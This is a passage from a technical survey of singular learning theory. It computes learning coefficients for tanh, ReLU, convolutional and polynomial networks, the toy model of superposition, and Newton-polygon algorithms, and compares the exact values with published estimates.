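Her 2019 paper generalizes this kind of scaling to the rational blow-up, in which coordinates can scale with different fractional powers of the new variable. For the earlier example K = a² + b⁴, we can set a = u and b = u^(1/2)v in one chart. Then K = u²(1 + v⁴), the Jacobian is u^(1/2), and the ratio is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4, which took repeated ordinary blow-ups to reach.

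With 100 hidden units and n = 1000, λ log n − log log n is about 32.6, while the BIC penalty is about 691. The smaller figure is rough because the derivation assumes that t is small, but for H = 100 the relevant t is about n^(−1/42), or 0.85 at n = 1000. The high-order terms in the Taylor series of tanh also have small coefficients (about 0.0002 for x¹⁹), so they are hard to detect in a sample of this size. The bounded term that the expansion leaves out is probably large here.

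### Kurumadani's counting rule

Kurumadani gives an upper bound for any smooth activation function and any number of inputs and outputs, and explains it as a shopping problem. Let H′ = H − H0 be the number of redundant units, and consider the true parameter where all their weights are zero. The problem has these quantities:

| In the shop | In the network |
|---|---|
| Budget | NH′, the number of redundant input weights |
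| Demand | MH′, the number of redundant output weights |
| Prices | the orders at which σ has a non-zero derivative at 0 |
| Stock at price s | M times the number of monomials of order s in the N inputs |

We buy the cheapest items first, until we have met the demand or spent the budget. The last item can be a fraction. The bound is then

2λ ≤ (M + N)H0 + number of items bought.

Each item stands for one sum that must be zero. Each of the H0 units needed to represent the true function contributes all M + N of its parameters.

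For tanh with one input, one output and a true function of zero, the items have sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on, with one item of each size. If the total size is limited to 9, the first three items fit, so 2λ = 3. If the limit is 10, a seventh of the fourth item also fits, so 2λ = 22/7 and λ = 11/7. These values agree with the formula above. Minimizing E over θ and maximizing the number of items are dual linear programs, so they always give the same value.

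The rule makes it easy to compare activation functions. These are the values for one input, one output and a true function of zero:

| H | tanh | swish (upper bound) | exp(x) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.167 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.667 | 1.875 |
| 100 | 5 | 5.225 | 6.821 |

Aoyagi's formula covers orders with a constant spacing, so the values for tanh and exp(x) − 1 are exact. Swish has a gap of 1 followed by gaps of 2, so for H > 1 the table gives only Kurumadani's bound. For large H, λ grows like √(H/2) for exp(x) − 1 and like (√H)/2 for tanh, which is smaller by a factor of √2. The bound for swish grows at the same rate as λ for tanh. The difference comes from the missing orders. Tanh units produce only odd functions, so their output weights never have to cancel an even power of x.

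The bound holds if the inputs have positive density around zero and the true units have non-zero input weights, no two of them equal or opposite. Kurumadani notes that discrete inputs need separate treatment. For example, if a single input takes only the values 0 and 1, all powers of x are the same function, and K depends only on Σ a_i σ(b_i). Then λ = 1/2 for tanh with any number of units. For polynomial activation functions, the bound applies only when the true function is zero.

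### Several inputs

The square-root growth is specific to networks with one input. With N inputs there are many more monomials of each order, so more of the sums have low order. If H is large enough that the budget is used up first, the number of sums it covers grows like H^(N/(N+1)) for a fixed number of outputs.

With many inputs, even moderately wide networks stay far from this regime. For tanh units with ten inputs, one output and a true function of zero, the Taylor expansion has 10 monomials of degree 1, 220 of degree 3 and 2002 of degree 5. The sum of the degrees of the H lowest-degree odd monomials stays within 10H, the number of input weights, until H reaches about 157,000. Up to that width the bound is H/2, which comes from setting every output weight to zero, whereas d/2 is 5.5H.

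The linear network tells us when such bounds are exact. If σ′(0) is not zero, the first-order sums are the entries of AB. A true function of zero therefore imposes all the conditions of the linear network and more, so λ is at least the reduced-rank value for the same M, N and H. The two meet when one side of the network is much larger than the other:

λ = MH/2 if N ≥ M + H,
λ = NH/2 if M ≥ N + H.

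For example, a tanh network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has λ = 500 when the true function is zero, while d/2 is 39,700.

When the sizes are closer, the counting rule can overestimate λ. For a network with two inputs, two outputs and two tanh units, the rule gives λ ≤ 2, but Aoyagi proves that the exact value is 5/3.

The rule does not account for parameters at which the two units have nearly parallel input weights. These parameters give 5/3 as follows. If all four input weights are of size ε^(1/6), they contribute 4/6 to the exponent. The third-order sums are then about √ε and impose no further restriction. The first-order sums must also be at most about √ε. The small input weights already reduce these sums by a factor of ε^(1/6), so the remaining condition is that a product of two 2×2 matrices be no larger than ε^(1/3).

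We can satisfy this condition by making three numbers as small as ε^(1/3). One is the component of the second unit's input weights perpendicular to those of the first. The other two are the combined output weights along the units' shared direction. These three numbers add 3/3 = 1 to the exponent, for a total of 5/3. For a fixed pair of input vectors that aren't parallel, all four combinations of output weights would have to be small.

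The bound is strict in one linear case for the same reason. For two tanh units and N = M ≥ 2, Aoyagi's theorem gives N − 1/3, compared with N − 1/2 for the linear network and N from the counting rule.

Adding a unit can remove the overestimate. With two inputs, two outputs and three tanh units, the limit on total size is 6. All four items of size 1 and two thirds of an item of size 3 fit within this limit, which gives λ ≤ 7/3. This bound equals Aoyagi's exact value.

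Kurumadani proves that his bound is exact if a certain matrix of derivatives has full rank for all non-zero input weights of the redundant units. This matrix generalizes the Vandermonde matrix above. If it loses full rank at some of these input weights, proving exactness requires examining those weights separately, as Aoyagi does for one input. For tanh networks with several inputs, Kurumadani finds that his bound is consistent with two of Aoyagi's bounds from 2013.

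In 2010, Aoyagi conjectured that her upper bounds for several inputs were exact. The counting rule shows that this is false for a tanh network with two inputs, one output, five hidden units and a true function of zero. With M outputs, H hidden units and more inputs than outputs, the 2010 bound is MH/2, which is 5/2 here. The counting rule takes odd-degree monomials in the inputs, lowest degree first, until their degrees add up to the number of input weights, which is 10. The last monomial may be taken in part, and λ is at most half the number taken. There are two monomials of degree 1 and four of degree 3, so we take both of degree 1 and 8/3 of those of degree 3. The total is 14/3, so λ is at most 7/3.

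Kurumadani's earlier bound, from smooth points only, can by his own account be far above the known values for these networks.

### Redundant units that copy a true unit

If the true function is not zero, a redundant unit can either vanish or have the same input weights as a true unit and split that unit's output weights with it. If the activation function is odd, as tanh is, the redundant unit can also have the opposite input weights.

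Suppose the network has one input, one output and two units, and the true function is a*σ(b*x). Near the parameter where the second unit has zero weights, K is equivalent to x₁² + x₂² + a₂²b₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the errors in the first unit's weights. Each of the three terms contributes ½ to λ, so λ = 3/2 there.

If both units have input weights near b*, let x₁ be the error in the total output weight and x₂ the error in the average input weight, weighted by the output weights. The first unit can correct both errors, leaving a second-order effect of the difference v between the two input weights. Near a₂ = 0, K is equivalent to x₁² + x₂² + a₂²v⁴, so λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4. Copying therefore lowers λ by 3/4 from d/2 = 2, while zeroing lowers it by only 1/2.

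In Kurumadani's shop, copying removes the item at price 1 but restores the even orders. The Taylor expansion is now around b*x instead of 0, where tanh has derivatives of every order. With one input and one output, the prices are 2, 3, 4 and so on, with one item each. For tanh, the prices for zeroed units are still 1, 3, 5 and so on. Copying therefore has the advantage at first and loses it when many units are redundant. The table gives both coefficients for one true tanh unit, recalculated from Kurumadani's general bound:

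| Redundant units | All copies | All zero | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.667 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.833 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.1 | 6 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.571 | 11 |
| 25 | 3.857 | 3.5 | 26 |
| 100 | 7.357 | 6 | 101 |

Copying gives the smaller coefficient for up to eight redundant units, the two coefficients are equal at nine, and zeroing gives the smaller one for ten or more. For tanh networks with one input, the smaller coefficient is the exact λ.

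Kurumadani illustrates his proof with the true function tanh(x) and a network of four tanh units, three of which are set to zero. Successive blow-ups give the ratios 5/2, 2, 11/6, 15/8, 19/10 and 5/2, so the local coefficient at that point is at most 11/6. Three copies give 5/3, which is the learning coefficient of this network.

We could also make some redundant units copies of true units and set the others to zero. Aoyagi shows that the local coefficient is a sum over groups of units with the same input weights, where opposite weights count as the same for tanh. Within a group, each added unit raises the coefficient by no more than the one before it. Splitting the redundant units therefore never gives a lower coefficient than copying them all or setting them all to zero, whichever gives the lower value. For the same reason, spreading the copies over several true units doesn't lower the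 coefficient.

Whether copying or zeroing redundant units is better depends on σ and the number of outputs. For exp(x) − 1, copying is always at least as good, because the expansion around zero has terms of every order. For swish with one to three outputs, the bound for copies is no higher than for zeroed units, up to 17 redundant units. For tanh with two outputs, copies have the lower coefficient for two to four redundant units, and the coefficients are equal for one and for five to eight. With M ≥ 3 outputs, copying is at least as good up to M + 3 redundant units.

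Kurumadani's calculation for copied units covers only networks with one input, while Aoyagi's 2010 bounds also cover networks with several. For a network with two inputs, two outputs, one true tanh unit and one redundant unit, the coefficient is at most 11/4 when the redundant unit copies the true one and 3 when the redundant unit is zeroed. Half the parameter count, d/2, is 4.

Each true unit adds its full share of parameters to λ, while redundant units add much less. For ten tanh units with one input and one output, λ varies with the number of true units as follows:

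| True units H0 | λ | d/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.571 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.375 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 9 | 9.25 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

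## ReLU networks

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs ReLU(t) = max(0, t). We say it fires when t is positive. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0, so it has no Taylor series there, and the sums-of-powers method that works for tanh does not apply. K can also fail to be analytic, and both Hironaka's theorem and Watanabe's free energy formula require an analytic K.

In a one-unit network a·ReLU(bx + β) with inputs between −1 and 1, the unit never fires if β < −|b|, so the output is zero whatever the value of a. When the true function is zero, K is therefore zero on an open set of parameters. An analytic K could be zero on an open set only if it were zero everywhere. Because K is zero on this set, the prior probability of K < ε does not shrink to zero with ε, so its exponent λ is 0 and the Bayesian penalty stays bounded as n grows. The same holds for any number of such units.

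*Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the loss on a finite dataset is analytic at almost every parameter if the activation function is piecewise analytic. This does not solve the problem, because λ depends on the neighbourhood of the true parameters. The set of true parameters often has zero volume, so the loss could be non-analytic at all of them. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) has a theorem that relates local coefficients to generalization error for analytic losses, but its experiments do not clearly support the same relation for ReLU networks.

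Two properties of ReLU make some calculations possible anyway. First, as *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes, the network is affine (linear plus a constant) on each region of input space where the same units fire. Second, multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Even a ReLU unit needed to represent the true function therefore has one free parameter, whereas such a tanh unit has none.

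### Aoyagi's theorem for one hidden layer

The network is y = A·ReLU(Bx + β) + noise, where β contains one bias for each of the H hidden units. It has d = H(M + N + 1) parameters. Aoyagi calculates the coefficient at a true parameter in three steps:

1. Remove every unit that never fires, at the true parameter or near it.
2. Put units that fire on the same region of input space into one group.
3. Treat each group as a linear network, and add the reduced-rank coefficients of all the groups.

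Each group has N + 1 inputs instead of N because a bias is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. To illustrate the first step, Aoyagi uses two non-negative inputs and the units ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1). The second unit always outputs 0, so its weights have no effect on K.

The groups separate because K is a sum of integrals over the regions. Suppose only group 1 fires on one region and both groups fire on another. The first region requires group 1's affine map to be correct, and the second requires the sum of the two maps to be correct. The ideal rule lets us subtract the first condition from the second, so each map must be correct on its own. Since the groups share no parameters, their coefficients add.

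If every unit switches on at a different boundary and none is redundant, each group contains one unit and contributes (M + N)/2. With ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, the total is 27.5, while d/2 is 30. The difference of 2.5 comes from the five free scales.

Aoyagi's paper is a preprint from 2025. She thanks reviewers in it but names no journal, so its peer-review status is unclear.

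### One input and no biases

The network Σ a_i ReLU(b_i x) with H units is a simple test of the theorem. Let the true function be zero, and let the inputs take both signs. If all the b_i are positive, the network computes x Σ a_i b_i for positive x and zero for negative x. It equals the true function exactly when Σ a_i b_i = 0, so λ = 1/2 for every H. The same is true if all the b_i are negative. With tanh units, λ grows like the square root of H and is 5 for H = 100.

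If some input weights are positive and others negative, the sum of a_i b_i must be zero over each of the two groups, and the local coefficient is 1.

Aoyagi's proof takes the regions from the weights at the true parameter and does not consider how the regions change near it. This matters at b_i = 0, where a small change can put unit i into either group. In this network we can fill the gap by dividing the parameter space into the 2^H sign patterns. Within each pattern the groups are fixed and K is equivalent to a polynomial. The coefficient is 1/2 for the two patterns in which all signs agree and 1 for the others. λ is the smallest of these values, so λ = 1/2 is correct for the whole network.

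### Boundaries that move

The division into sign patterns works because every unit switches on or off at x = 0. A unit with a bias instead switches at x = −β/b, which changes with the weights.

Suppose that the true function is ReLU(x), the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and two units with biases each supply a positive part of the function. At the true parameter both switch on at x = 0. Nearby, let u and v be the errors in the slope and intercept of the network's function to the right of both switching points, and let δ be the distance between those points. Even if u = v = 0, the function is wrong between the two switching points. The error there has a size proportional to δ on an interval whose length is also proportional to δ, so its square integrates to a multiple of δ³. Hence K is equivalent to

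u² + v² + δ³, with δ ≥ 0,

and the local coefficient is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3.

Aoyagi's formula does not give this value. The two units are active on the same region, so they form one group with M = 1, N + 1 = 2 and r = 1, and the formula gives 1. Counting them as two groups gives 2. The formula is correct for a unit that shares its boundary with no other unit, because shifting that boundary changes the function by an amount proportional to the shift. When two units share a boundary, the effects of shifting their boundaries can cancel everywhere except in the narrow gap between the shifted boundaries.

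The smallest coefficient for this network is still 1, because the second unit can be inactive on every input. The formula therefore gives the correct global λ here, but it can fail to give the local coefficient when units share a boundary that crosses the inputs.

### Deep networks larger than the truth requires

Aoyagi writes that the benefit of depth in linear networks extends to ReLU units, but her ReLU theorem covers only one hidden layer. For deeper networks, *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) gives an upper bound that does not require K to be analytic.

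They assume that a smaller ReLU network with d* parameters, including biases, generated the data. The model has at least as many layers, and each layer is at least as wide as the corresponding true layer. Any extra layers are at least as wide as the last true hidden layer. If the inputs are bounded or non-negative, the expected free energy is at most

nS + (d*/2) log n + a constant,

where S is the entropy of the true distribution. The size of the model affects only the constant.

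The proof finds a large set of parameters where K is at most a constant divided by n:

1. Some of the units copy the true network, with each weight and bias within about 1/√n of its true value.
2. The redundant units have negative input weights and biases. Since the outputs of the layer before are never negative, these units never fire, and their output weights can take any values.
3. In the extra layers, the units that carry the signal have positive biases and weight matrices close to the identity. They always fire, so these layers are affine, and the output layer reverses their combined effect.

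Only the d* parameters in the copy and the output layer must be within 1/√n of particular values. The prior probability of the set is therefore at least a constant multiple of n^(−d*/2), and its negative logarithm gives the bound.

Suppose the true network has ten inputs, two hidden layers of five units and one output, so d* = 91. A model with four hidden layers of 100 units has d = 31,501 parameters. The bound on the coefficient is 45.5, while d/2 is about 15,750. Adding more hidden layers to the model would not change the bound. Each true hidden unit also has a free scale, so we can extend the set in the proof and subtract 1/2 for each of the ten hidden units, which lowers the bound to 40.5.

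The bound is higher for inputs that are unbounded and take both signs. With such inputs, negative weights in the first hidden layer don't guarantee that its redundant units output zero. Nagayasu and Watanabe instead require the weights from these units to the true units in the next layer to be near zero. The example has 95 × 5 such weights, which raise the bound from 45.5 to 283.

This result concerns the free energy. It bounds the generalization error by λ/n only if the error has an expansion of that form, which Nagayasu and Watanabe assume but do not prove for ReLU networks.

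### Convolutional layers and skip connections

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. In *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (2023), Nagayasu and Watanabe extend their bound to ReLU networks that have convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, then averaging over positions, fully connected layers and a softmax output.

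Each extra convolutional layer does raise this bound, by (9F² + F)/2, where F is the number of filters in the last true convolutional layer. This is half the number of weights and biases needed to copy F channels. Convolutional layers differ from fully connected ones here because a 3×3 filter mixes neighbouring positions, which later layers cannot easily reverse. But only the 8F² weights away from the filters' centres mix positions. The first fully connected layer could compensate for changes in the other weights and the biases, so the increase per layer should fall to 4F².

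A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output. The extra filters can stay inactive while the skip connection carries the signal, and the bound returns to d*/2 for any number of extra blocks.

Nagayasu and Watanabe tested this on 4×4 images with two classes. They trained a network with two filters to serve as the true distribution, then used Langevin dynamics to sample the posteriors of larger networks with four filters per layer. The third column shows the average over ten runs, with its standard error.

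| Extra convolutional layers | Skip connections | n × test error | Bound on λ | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
| 1 | no | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| 2 | no | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| 1 | yes | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| 2 | yes | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

All the errors are below d/2, and with two extra layers the network with skip connections has a much smaller error than the one without them. But three of the five averages exceed the upper bound. Without skip connections, the error falls with the first extra layer, then rises with the second. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute this fall to a sampler that had not converged, so the experiment is only weak evidence for the bounds.

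### The toy model of superposition

Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues introduced a toy model of it in 2022, and Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated some of its local learning coefficients. The network compresses c inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

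f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W has size 2×c. In each observation, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1 and the others are zero. The loss is the mean squared reconstruction error. With c = 6 there are 18 parameters, so d/2 = 9.

The model cannot perfectly reconstruct six inputs, so it does not contain the true distribution. The local learning coefficient at a minimum w* therefore depends on how the loss rises above its value at w*, instead of on K.

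Each column of W corresponds to one input and is a point in the plane. In the solutions that Chen and colleagues call k-gons, k of these points are the corners of a regular polygon around the origin, and the other columns are zero. In the 4-gon, the four nonzero columns have length 1 and their biases are zero. It reconstructs four inputs exactly, because no two corners are less than 90° apart. In the 5-gon, neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so each input would also raise its neighbours' outputs, but biases of −0.28 keep those outputs at zero until the input exceeds about two thirds.

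In the 6-gon, rotating all the columns together leaves the loss unchanged, but the loss rises quadratically in the other 17 directions, so the coefficient is 17/2 = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth output is always zero. Its bias can take any negative value and its column can move within a small disc, which frees three more parameters and lowers the coefficient to 7. In a variant called the 5⁺-gon, the sixth output is always 1/12, the average value of that input. The column and bias are no longer free, so the coefficient is again 8.5.

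The 4-gons are harder to analyze because the second derivatives of the loss there depend on the direction of approach. For c = 4, Chen and colleagues list the values 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for different directions. For c > 4, they do not determine the coefficient.

The comparison rule gives a single value because it does not use second derivatives. For c = 4, a change in any of the four lengths, four biases or three independent angles raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change, up to bounded factors. For example, two columns that move closer together interfere with each other unless a negative bias prevents it, and that bias also raises the loss quadratically. The loss is therefore equivalent to a sum of 11 squares, and the coefficient is 11/2 = 5.5. For c = 6, moving either of the two zero columns in any direction interferes with a corner's output, which adds four squares. The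 biases of these two columns can take any negative value, so they add no squares, and the coefficient is 15/2 = 7.5.

This table compares the values for c = 6 with the estimates of Chen and colleagues. The standard deviations are over sampling chains.

| Solution | Loss | Local coefficient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 0.111 | 7.5 | 5.30 (0.04) |
| 5-gon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.71 (0.85) |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.91 (1.27) |
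| 6-gon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.03 (0.59) |

The last three estimates are too high by between 0.5 and 1.4, and two of them exceed d/2. The estimate for the 4-gon is 2.2 too low. The estimates place the 4-gon below the 5-gon, the reverse of their exact order, although Chen and colleagues write that the estimates rank the solutions as theory predicts. Too small a step size makes the estimate too low, which may explain the error for the 4-gon. There, Chen and colleagues used a fifth of the 5-gon's step size to keep the sampler from escaping to a better solution, and ran the same 10,000 steps.

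Chen and colleagues also predict the sample size at which the posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. The 6-gon's loss is 0.0206 lower and its coefficient is 1.5 higher, and the normal prior adds about 2.75 to its free energy because its weights are larger. The two free energies are equal at n = 601, and in the paper's simulations the posterior moves between 600 and 700. The agreement is less certain than it looks, because this calculation uses the full squared error, while the likelihood in the paper uses half of it. Using half the squared error would raise the predicted sample size to about 1300.

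During training by SGD, the loss stays for a while near that of one of these solutions, then drops suddenly to that of another. The estimated coefficient rises at each drop, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that SGD moves from simple solutions to complex ones. But all the observed transitions except one start from variants of the 4-gon, where the estimates are least reliable. They never saw SGD move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the posterior does. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists as an open question whether singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

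## Polynomial networks

In a polynomial network, each hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power q. With L matrices and no biases, the network is

y = A_L σ(A_(L−1) ⋯ σ(A₁x)) + noise, where σ(t) = t^q.

Each output is a polynomial of degree q^(L−1) in the inputs, whose coefficients are polynomials in the weights. K is therefore equivalent to a finite sum of squared errors in these coefficients. We don't need an infinite Taylor series, as we do for tanh units, or a division of the input space into regions, as we do for ReLU units.

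The smallest example, y = b(ax)^q + noise with q ≥ 2, has one input, one hidden unit and one output. If the true function is cx^q, K is equivalent to (ba^q − c)². When c ≠ 0, the true parameters form a smooth curve and K rises quadratically away from it, so λ = 1/2. When c = 0, K is b²a^(2q), a product of powers with ratios 1/2 for b and 1/(2q) for a. Graziani uses this case to show that λ can fall to 1/(2q), which equals Kurumadani's bound. For q = 5 and n = 1000, the penalty λ log n is 3.5 when c ≠ 0 and 0.7 when c = 0.

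### Counting the directions in which the function can change

Multiplying a hidden unit's input weights by t and dividing its output weights by t^q leaves the function unchanged, so each hidden unit has one free scale, as a ReLU unit does. At any setting of the weights, small changes to them can therefore move the function in at most d′ independent directions, where d′ is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The exact number of directions is the rank of the derivative of the map from parameters to functions.

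Graziani proves that λ = d′/2 and m = 1 if this rank is d′ at every true parameter in the domain, the prior is positive, and at least one true parameter lies in the interior. This is the rule for smooth sets from the first section, with codimension d′.

Some networks never reach rank d′. With two inputs, two squaring units and one output, d = 6 and d′ = 4, but the network computes only quadratic forms in two variables, which have three coefficients, so its rank is at most 3. When the true function is x₁² + x₂², the fourth direction is a rotation, because x₁² + x₂² is also the sum of the squared coordinates along any two perpendicular directions. In such networks the largest rank that occurs replaces d′, so λ = 3/2 for this true function.

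Graziani's second theorem concerns parameters where the rank drops to some ρ < d′ although the network uses every unit. This means that every matrix has the largest rank its size allows, no hidden unit has only zero input weights or only zero output weights, and no two units in a layer have proportional input weights. If such a true parameter lies in the interior, then

λ ≤ (d′ + ρ)/4.

The proof treats the free scales as separate coordinates on which K does not depend, and applies the first-derivative bound (d + k)/4 to the remaining d′ coordinates. The bound could exceed d′/2, and would then be useless, if it were applied to all d coordinates. The local coefficient is also at least ρ/2, because K rises quadratically in ρ directions.

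A network with three inputs, four hidden units, one output and q = 4 shows such a drop. It has d = 16 and d′ = 12, so λ = 6 for a typical true function. Suppose instead that the true function is x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + (x₁ + x₂)⁴ + x₃⁴. The first three terms involve only x₁ and x₂. Their three units have six parameters in those two variables after we remove their scales, but a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, with every term of degree 4, has only five coefficients. One further direction therefore leaves the function unchanged, and ρ = 11. Graziani's bound gives λ ≤ 5.75. The local coefficient is 11/2 = 5.5, since K rises quadratically in every direction away from the true parameters nearby.

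### Nodes and cusps

The functions that a network can compute form a geometric set, which can have singular points of its own. Two plane curves illustrate the main kinds. The curve (t² − 1, t³ − t) has a node at the origin, where it crosses itself at t = 1 and t = −1. Near each of these values the squared distance from the origin grows quadratically, so λ = 1/2, as at every other point of the curve. The curve (t², t³) has a cusp, or sharp point, at the origin. The curve's derivative is zero at t = 0 and the squared distance from the origin is t⁴ + t⁶, so λ = 1/4.

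Each local coefficient depends only on a small neighbourhood of one parameter. The branches that cross at a node come from separate parts of parameter space, so no small neighbourhood contains parameters from both. The extra branch multiplies the prior mass near the true function by a constant, which affects only the bounded term of the free energy. But at a cusp the derivative loses rank at a single parameter, so λ falls.

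Graziani uses "cusp" and "node" more broadly. A cusp is any function with a parameter where the rank is below its usual value, even if the set of functions is smooth there. The zero function of y = b(ax)^q is an example. A node is a function whose parameters fall into separate pieces when we treat those that differ only by the network's symmetries as the same.

A singular point can also arise from parameters that go to infinity. As t goes to zero, [(x₁ + tx₂)^q − x₁^q]/t approaches q x₁^(q−1)x₂, while the output weights 1/t and −1/t grow without bound. For q > 2, no network with two hidden units and one output computes this limit. A bounded parameter domain excludes this case, so it does not affect λ either.

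### A singular function with the ordinary λ

In the polynomial networks that researchers had analyzed completely, a smaller network could compute every singular function. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (Graziani, 2026) gives examples of networks with singular functions that no smaller network can compute. One has two inputs, two hidden layers of two squaring units each, and two outputs. It has 12 weights and four free scales, so d′ = 8.

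Let u = x₁² + x₂² and v = x₁² − x₂², and let the true outputs be u² and v². Because u² − v² = (2x₁x₂)², the network can compute them in two ways:

| Inputs to the first hidden layer's units | Inputs to the second hidden layer's units | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | u and v | u² and v² |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | u and 2x₁x₂ | u² and u² − (2x₁x₂)² |

A third way requires complex weights. No rescaling or reordering of units turns one row of the table into the other. Changing the weights at each parameter can move the function in eight independent directions, but the two sets of directions together span at least nine dimensions, so two branches of an eight-dimensional set cross at this function. The rank is 8 at every true parameter, so λ = 4 and m = 1, while d/2 = 6.

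λ = 4 for every true function of this network whose two outputs are not proportional. The network can represent such a function only if all three matrices are invertible. By Graziani's calculation, the rank of the derivative can then fall below 8 only if one of the quadratic forms entering the second hidden layer divides the square of the other. Both forms are combinations of the same two squares, and since the second matrix is invertible, they have no common factor, so the rank is 8.

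For larger networks, *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if q > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), where D is the largest width, the rank drops exactly where some unit is inactive or has input weights proportional to another unit's. With three matrices and width 2, q must exceed 36. This condition is far from necessary, since the example above has full rank at q = 2. When the condition holds, λ = d′/2 for every function except those computed by a parameter with unused capacity and the limits of such functions.

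Graziani reaches the same conclusion for q ≥ 3 and one hidden layer that is at most as wide as the input and at least as wide as the output. For ten inputs, five cubic units and one output, this gives λ = 25, the same as for five bias-free ReLU units that switch at different boundaries.

Kohn and colleagues interpret the rank drop as a bias towards simpler networks, since the local coefficient is half the rank if K is exactly quadratic. In general, half the rank is only a lower bound. For y = b(ax)^q at a = 0, the rank is zero but the local coefficient is at least 1/(2q). Their theorem locates the parameters where the rank drops but does not give λ there.

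Graziani verified by exact arithmetic that nineteen architectures have singular functions of the new kind. For most of them only λ ≤ d′/2 is proved, because the functions may have further parameters that nobody has found. All his examples are nodes, so it is unknown whether a singular function of this kind can lower λ.

### Reading λ from a Newton polygon

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the local coefficient λ exactly for models with two parameters. It works whenever K is equivalent to a polynomial with rational coefficients, even where the rank drops.

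The algorithm uses the Newton polygon, the two-variable case of the Newton polyhedron from the first section. It plots the exponents of K, whereas the first section plotted those of the functions whose squares make up K. This doubles the polygon, so if the diagonal enters it at (δ, δ), λ is usually 1/δ.

One of the paper's examples is the polynomial

f = b⁵ + ab² + a³b + a⁶ + a³b² + a²b³.

If a model predicts f(a, b) and the true value is zero, then K is equivalent to f². The first four terms of f give the polygon's corners (0, 5), (1, 2), (3, 1) and (6, 0), and the other two terms give points inside it. The diagonal crosses the edge from (1, 2) to (3, 1) at (5/3, 5/3). Squaring f doubles the polygon, so δ = 10/3 and λ = 3/10.

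We can check this value by choosing a of size s and b of size s². The two terms on the edge, ab² and a³b, then both have size s⁵, and the other terms are smaller. K therefore has size s¹⁰ on a region of area about s³, which gives the exponent 3/10.

### Changing coordinates first

This reading fails when the terms on the edge nearly cancel along a curve. For

K = (a + b)² + 2a⁴ + b⁴,

the lowest terms give the points (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The diagonal meets their edge at (1, 1), which suggests λ = 1, the regular value. But those terms vanish along the line b = −a, where K is only of fourth order. With s = a + b as a coordinate in place of b, K is equivalent to s² + a⁴. Now δ = 4/3, and λ = 3/4.

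In general, the algorithm factors the polynomial formed by the terms on an edge. If a factor b − ca^p occurs more than δ times, the algorithm replaces b by b + ca^p and draws the polygon again, exchanging the roles of a and b where necessary. If no factor occurs that often, it returns 1/δ.

Varchenko introduced this method in 1976, but it does not always terminate. For K = (b − a − ab)², the true parameters form the curve b = a/(1 − a) = a + a² + a³ + …, and each substitution removes only one term of this infinite series. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that the algorithm can stop after (d_b + ½)d_a steps, where d_a and d_b are the degrees of K in a and b. If a factor still occurs too often then, λ is 1 divided by the number of times it occurs. In this example, the limit is five steps and the factor occurs twice, so λ = 1/2, which is the correct value for a smooth curve.

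The global λ also depends on true parameters away from the origin. At all but finitely many of them, the local coefficient is 1/k, where k is the power of the factor of K that vanishes there. For K = b²a^(2q), the factors b² and a^(2q) give 1/2 and 1/(2q). For each remaining point, we have to shift the origin there and run the algorithm, but the current version cannot handle points with irrational coordinates.

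### Repeated weights

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues apply the algorithm to networks that use the same 2×2 matrix in every layer:

W = (a + b, a²; a², b²).

The network has two parameters at any depth. The true function is zero, which the network computes only when a = b = 0, so the local coefficient at the origin is also the global λ. The table compares the exact values with estimates from SGLD, the sampler described in the section on deep linear networks. Dashes mark networks for which the algorithm did not finish within an hour.

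| L | λ, q = 2 | Estimate | λ, q = 3 | Estimate | λ, q = 4 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 3/4 | 0.677 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 3/16 | 0.081 | 3/20 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 3/52 | 0.025 | 1/28 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 3/160 | 0.007 | – | – |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | – | – | – | – |

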